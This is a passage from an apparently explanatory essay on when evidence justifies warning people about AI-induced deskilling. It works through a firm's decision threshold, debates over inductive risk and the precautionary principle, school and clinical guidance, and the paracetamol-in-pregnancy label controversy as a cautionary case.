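The quarterly practice sessions fall between the two. They cost the firm $240,000 a year. If the loss is real and averages one fault in ten, six more of the year's 60 repairs without AI will fail, costing $600,000. If practice prevents all of this, B is $360,000 and the threshold is 240 / 600, or 40 per cent. This threshold is inside the manager's range, so the decision depends on whether she believes 30 or 49 per cent.

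The threshold also depends on whether people can recover. If engineers get their skill back after a month of working alone, the email might prevent only 4 units instead of 10, and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Similar advice might prevent 40 units for a pupil who would otherwise never learn fractions and then struggle with everything built on them, so a probability above 2.5 per cent would be enough.

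She could also wait for better evidence. The two-year study described in the previous section has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real loss of skill and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the probability of a real loss is 30 per cent, starting practice sessions now would lose the firm an average of $60,000 a year, so she should wait. Starting them after the study, and only if it finds a loss of skill, would gain the firm an average of about $70,000 a year.

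At 49 per cent, starting now gains $54,000 a year. Waiting gains nothing for two years and about $129,000 a year afterwards. Because the firm can cancel the sessions, she should start now and stop if the study finds no loss. If it couldn't cancel them, waiting would be better, provided the benefits lasted more than about a year and a half after the study.

If every engineer practises, the firm will have no comparison group to show what happens without practice. It could instead offer the sessions to half its engineers, chosen at random, and test everyone later.

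### Does the cost of a mistake belong in science?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid thresholds like these, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. We would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

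Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave other people to weigh the consequences. The formula above works in roughly this way.

Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the consequences of error matter long before anyone reports a probability. In research on dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many tumours they showed. Counting doubtful cases as tumours will raise more false alarms, while leaving them out will miss more real harm. The manager faced a similar choice when she decided which studies to count as a single study, and her probability ranged from 30 to 49 per cent depending on that choice alone.

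In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence themselves. Someone who cares about doctors' skills has a reason to act on weaker evidence, but no extra reason to think that AI is eroding those skills. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth attempting, provided that researchers publish the choices behind their probability and show how different choices would change it.

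### The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments have often appealed to the *precautionary principle* when harms were uncertain. The principle comes in weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak one, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The much stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

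Applied to AI, the weak form would allow the manager's email but would not specify how much evidence a more burdensome step needs. The strong form might stop her firm from using an assistant until someone had shown that it did not weaken skills. Showing this would take a long trial with hundreds of engineers in each group, even if AI did no harm.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak form of the precautionary principle is sensible but almost trivial, while the strong form gives no guidance because precautions create risks too. A hospital that switches off its AI colonoscopy software to protect doctors' skills may miss adenomas that the software would have marked. The strong form would therefore forbid the hospital both to use the software and to remove it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on one vivid danger and forget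 the others.

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that precautions have risks but denies that this makes the precautionary principle useless. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he argues that a precaution must be proportionate, which involves two tests. *Consistency* requires that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution does not also rule it out because of its side effects. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

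Switching off AI software in colonoscopy fails the consistency test, because if one before-and-after study were enough to justify doing so, the 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection would be more than enough to forbid it. Practice without AI on real patients could also fail, since those patients would lose whatever benefit the software brings, but practice on recorded examinations or a simulator would pass.

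Steel's reply removes the contradiction, but someone still has to decide how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence, to justify a warning. When people can give even rough probabilities, the threshold is the better tool, because to set it they must state how bad it would be to warn needlessly and how bad it would be to fail to warn. The precautionary principle is more useful where any probability would be a guess, as with the effect of AI on general reasoning over decades.

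### Learners, experienced adults and a ladder of responses

Acting sooner is justified for children, partly because limiting what AI does for them sacrifices much less than limiting what it does for working adults. An engineer's repair to a payment system lets customers pay again, while a pupil's finished worksheet is useful only for what she learned by doing it. The evidence of harm is also better for learners, and a pupil who never formed a skill can't recover it with a few weeks of practice.

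Trainee doctors and junior engineers fall in between, because their work matters to patients and customers as well as to their own education. A trainee doctor could commit to a diagnosis before the AI checks it, which preserves some of the practice while still giving the patient the AI's help.

Adults may also decide that a skill isn't worth keeping. Kevin Crowston, interviewed by Scientific American, hopes that awareness of deskilling will make people consider "which skills people want to maintain and which they're willing to outsource". Making that choice is reasonable for mental arithmetic but less so for a doctor's skills, because patients bear the loss without having agreed to it.

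The responses in this table run roughly from cheap to expensive. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence to late 2026.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Justified now? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the uncertainty | A believable mechanism | Yes, for everyone |
| Advise habits, such as trying a problem before asking AI | A credible signal, even from one imperfect study | Yes, for learners and for adults who hand over whole tasks |
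| Schedule practice without AI | Some evidence of loss, and a real need to work without AI | Yes, for trainees; for experienced adults, where AI can fail and mistakes are serious |
| Change product defaults | Trials showing that the new default protects learning | Yes, in products for pupils; not in tools for professionals |
| Issue a formal warning | Agreement between studies with different weaknesses, and an estimate of size | Possibly, about tools that do learners' practice for them; not for experienced adults |
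| Restrict use | Strong evidence of serious harm that milder steps don't prevent | Only narrowly, such as in lessons that teach the skill |

The order of these steps isn't fixed. A default that users can change with one click may be less of a burden than paid practice, and a formal warning that frightens people away from a useful tool may do more harm than a narrow restriction. The passage of time alone shouldn't trigger stronger steps, and if better studies find no loss, existing measures should be scaled back.

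### What governments, professional bodies and companies advise

England has taken the strongest precautions for children. In *Generative AI* (2026), its safety standards for products used in schools and colleges, the Department for Education asks developers to make every effort to reduce "cognitive deskilling". It expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. Products should offer hints first, ask pupils what they have tried, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often pupils ask the system to do the work, for instance by clicking a button that reveals the answer. The department says it may change these expectations as evidence develops.

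In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said the standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". The standards are a sensible attempt to do this, but the claim is too strong because a pupil can still open an ordinary chatbot at home.

Advice for health workers is newer and vaguer. HIQA, Ireland's health and social care regulator, published the country's first national guidance on AI in these services in July 2026. Its announcement focuses on accountability and patient safety and does not mention skills, although The Irish Times put that risk in its headline, *Overreliance on AI risks 'deskilling' health sector staff, report warns* (2026). *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes US hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

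*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), the British Society of Echocardiography's position statement on AI in heart ultrasound, lists deskilling as a concern. It recommends training in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. This training would help staff catch a faulty measurement but would do little to keep them able to make the measurement themselves. Patients the society consulted wanted staff to stay competent for times when the AI is wrong or unavailable. The statement does not propose any regular work without AI, though that would be the obvious way to meet their request.

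Other clinicians do propose practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues call for scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who want the same for trainee endoscopists, add that professional societies, including the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, are preparing guidelines on training with AI, but from scarce evidence. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, recommend that medical trainees have practice sessions free of all digital aids, but also acknowledge that systematic evidence of deskilling is limited.

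Official advice can also go further than the research supports. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, opens by stating that research suggests overusing AI can hurt critical thinking, clinical skills and creativity. A doctor could easily miss how much of that research studied students or relied on people rating their own thinking.

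AI companies have mostly responded with product features. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions over finished answers. These modes are aimed at people who want to learn, so an engineer trying to close a ticket has little reason to switch one on. In TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, an Anthropic engineer warns against giving AI too much control, but this is one employee's opinion, not company guidance.

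### Do the remedies work?

The evidence is strongest for changing what a learner's assistant does. In the Turkish school trial, teacher-written hints prevented most of the loss, which supports England's rule on hints.

The rest of the rule is less certain. Students in Fischer, Rau and Rilke's study did worse when they had to read alone before using the tutor, so insisting on an attempt may sometimes slow people down. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, which the English standards discourage as a default. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system.

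The researchers tested their own remedy, which left the answers available and told people how they were using them. After asking for one complete answer, participants without this feedback asked for another on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those with it. On the later test, people who received only the feedback solved 67 per cent of problems, compared with 62 per cent for those with the assistant alone and 65 per cent for those without AI. The feedback may therefore have offset the assistant's negative effect, but there is no sign that it made people better than working without AI would have. The researchers used the more lenient one-sided tests, and the whole experiment took place in a single session.

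A general warning label is a much weaker remedy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

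The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The more explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained about as sure they were in the right and about as willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

The labels may still have helped. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, and for the two explicit labels, the intervals for people's belief that they were right include improvements as large as 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment was also about flattery, not skills. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a banner reading "AI may weaken your skills" would change what an engineer does when a program breaks.

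If all the engineers spend time on the manager's email but only a fifth follow it, the email prevents 2 units of loss instead of 10. The time spent still counts as 1 unit of loss, so the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and her estimate no longer justifies sending the email. If the engineers who ignore the advice also spend no time on it, the time lost falls too and the threshold barely changes.

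Nobody appears to have tested whether regular practice without AI preserves the skills of experienced professionals. The best supporting evidence comes from pilots, whose recent practice predicted accurate manual flying better than their total experience did. This makes regular practice a plausible remedy but doesn't show how much is needed. The amount could vary by profession, with four hours a quarter being plenty for an endoscopist but far too little for an engineer.

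### A contested warning: paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration began changing the label of the painkiller acetaminophen (also called paracetamol, and often sold in the US as Tylenol). According to *FDA Responds to Evidence of Possible Association Between Autism and Acetaminophen Use* (2025), the new label would reflect evidence that use in pregnancy may be associated with autism and ADHD in children. President Trump went further and advised pregnant women against taking the drug.

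Consultant360's *Federal Officials Plan Label Change on the Risk of Acetaminophen Use* explains that officials relied on a review by Mount Sinai and Harvard researchers of more than 40 observational studies. But pregnant women take paracetamol (acetaminophen) for fever, infection or pain, and any of these could affect the child or reflect something in the family's genes. This problem, called confounding by indication, also affected research on anaesthetics.

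Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) studied almost 2.5 million children in Sweden. Children whose mothers had used acetaminophen during pregnancy had a 5 per cent higher rate of autism than other children (a ratio of 1.05, interval 1.02 to 1.08). An association that small has an E-value of about 1.28, so a weak confounder could produce it. Between siblings, one exposed in the womb and one not, the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04), and the result for ADHD was similar.

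Sibling comparisons can hide a real effect when researchers record exposure badly. The Swedish records listed only 7.5 per cent of mothers as users, far fewer than surveys usually find, so the unexposed group probably included many children whose mothers had taken the drug. That could conceal a small risk, especially from long or heavy use, but it is a poor reason to believe the risk is large.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight* reports that the FDA cited two smaller cohorts that suggested a link but did not mention the Swedish study. The agency's letter to doctors, reproduced in Healthcare Journal of Arkansas' *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (2025), was more careful about the evidence. It says that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that contrary studies exist.

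People heard a different message. According to news reports cited in *This Week at FDA*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, FDA commissioner Marty Makary told a television interviewer there was overwhelming evidence of a causal relationship. The European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization disagreed and supported the drug's use in pregnancy.

Research since then has mostly gone against the warning. In June, *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported another sibling comparison. *最新研究破除川普警告* (TechNews, 2026), which apparently covers the same study, gives its size as about 700,000 mother–child pairs. In October, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) described a review in which the apparent risks shrank when the reviewers excluded weaker studies. If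 paracetamol were harmful, the apparent risks would not usually shrink in better studies.

These later results don't prove that warning in 2025 was wrong, since a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. The better objection is that a false alarm can cause harm. In its own release, reprinted in Indian Pharma Post's *FDA responds to evidence of possible association between autism and acetaminophen use* (2025), the FDA notes that high fever in pregnancy can endanger the child and that aspirin and ibuprofen have well-documented harmful effects on the fetus. A woman who avoids paracetamol may face one of these better-established risks instead.

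Advice to take no more paracetamol than necessary during pregnancy would have needed little evidence, because following it has little downside. Advice not to take the drug at all needed much stronger evidence. It also fails Steel's consistency test, since any standard of evidence loose enough to justify it would also justify advice against leaving a high fever untreated. In June 2026, the US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine affirmed the drug as the "first-line" treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*.

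### How a warning about AI could do harm

A warning about AI could push people towards something worse. A struggling pupil whose parents take away a good tutoring program may get no help at all, and an endoscopist who distrusts the software may ignore a correct mark. A warning that proves wrong can also make people less likely to believe later ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that Plato condemned writing for much the same reason that people now worry about AI, and hardly anyone thinks that literacy has made people less intelligent. This doesn't show that today's worry is wrong, but a government that announces a general mental decline and has to retract it will find it harder to persuade schools of a specific risk from using AI for homework.

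Even a correct figure can mislead. Rismanchian and colleagues describe the Turkish pupils' result as a 17 per cent fall in exam performance, which is about 5 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. A parent who reads only "17 per cent" may think that the child has lost a sixth of her mathematical ability.

People also need a way to check their own skills, because working with AI hides skill loss. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people's performance with access to AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Advice to "watch for signs that your skills are slipping" is therefore nearly useless unless it includes trying the task without AI.

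### What a good warning contains

A good warning states exactly what may happen, how confident its writers are, how large the loss could be, who is at risk, and what those people should do and need not do. The 2016 warning on anaesthetics, for example, included advice to parents not to delay urgent surgery. The spoken version must be no stronger than the written one, a requirement the paracetamol announcement did not meet.

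The writers should also state in advance which results would change their minds. For the engineers, a comparison lasting at least a year would justify a stronger response if it found an average loss of 0.4 faults or more that was still present after four weeks of practice. A comparison whose confidence interval excluded a loss that large would be a reason to withdraw the advice.

The manager's notice to her 200 engineers might read:

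> If an AI assistant does most of your debugging, you may become worse at finding faults without it. We don't know whether this happens to experienced engineers, because the evidence is weak. We put the chance of a loss big enough to affect our service at between 30 and 50 per cent. The evidence is better for people who are still learning. In several trials, people who let AI do their practice did worse on a test without it straight afterwards. In one of the more reliable trials, they solved about six fewer problems in every hundred. Other trials found that AI helped people learn when it explained things. There is no good evidence that using an assistant lowers general intelligence. We suggest that you keep using the assistant, but that once a week you choose a fault that isn't urgent and find the cause yourself before asking for help. If you have been an engineer for less than five years,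 we suggest doing this every day if you can, and asking the assistant to explain its repairs. We don't know whether this is enough practice, so half of you, chosen by lot, will also have four hours of paid practice each quarter, and we will test everyone without AI in a year. If the results rule out an average loss of 0.4 faults in ten among experienced engineers who had no extra practice, we will withdraw this advice for them. If they have lost more than that and four weeks of practice doesn't restore it, we will schedule regular practice for everyone.
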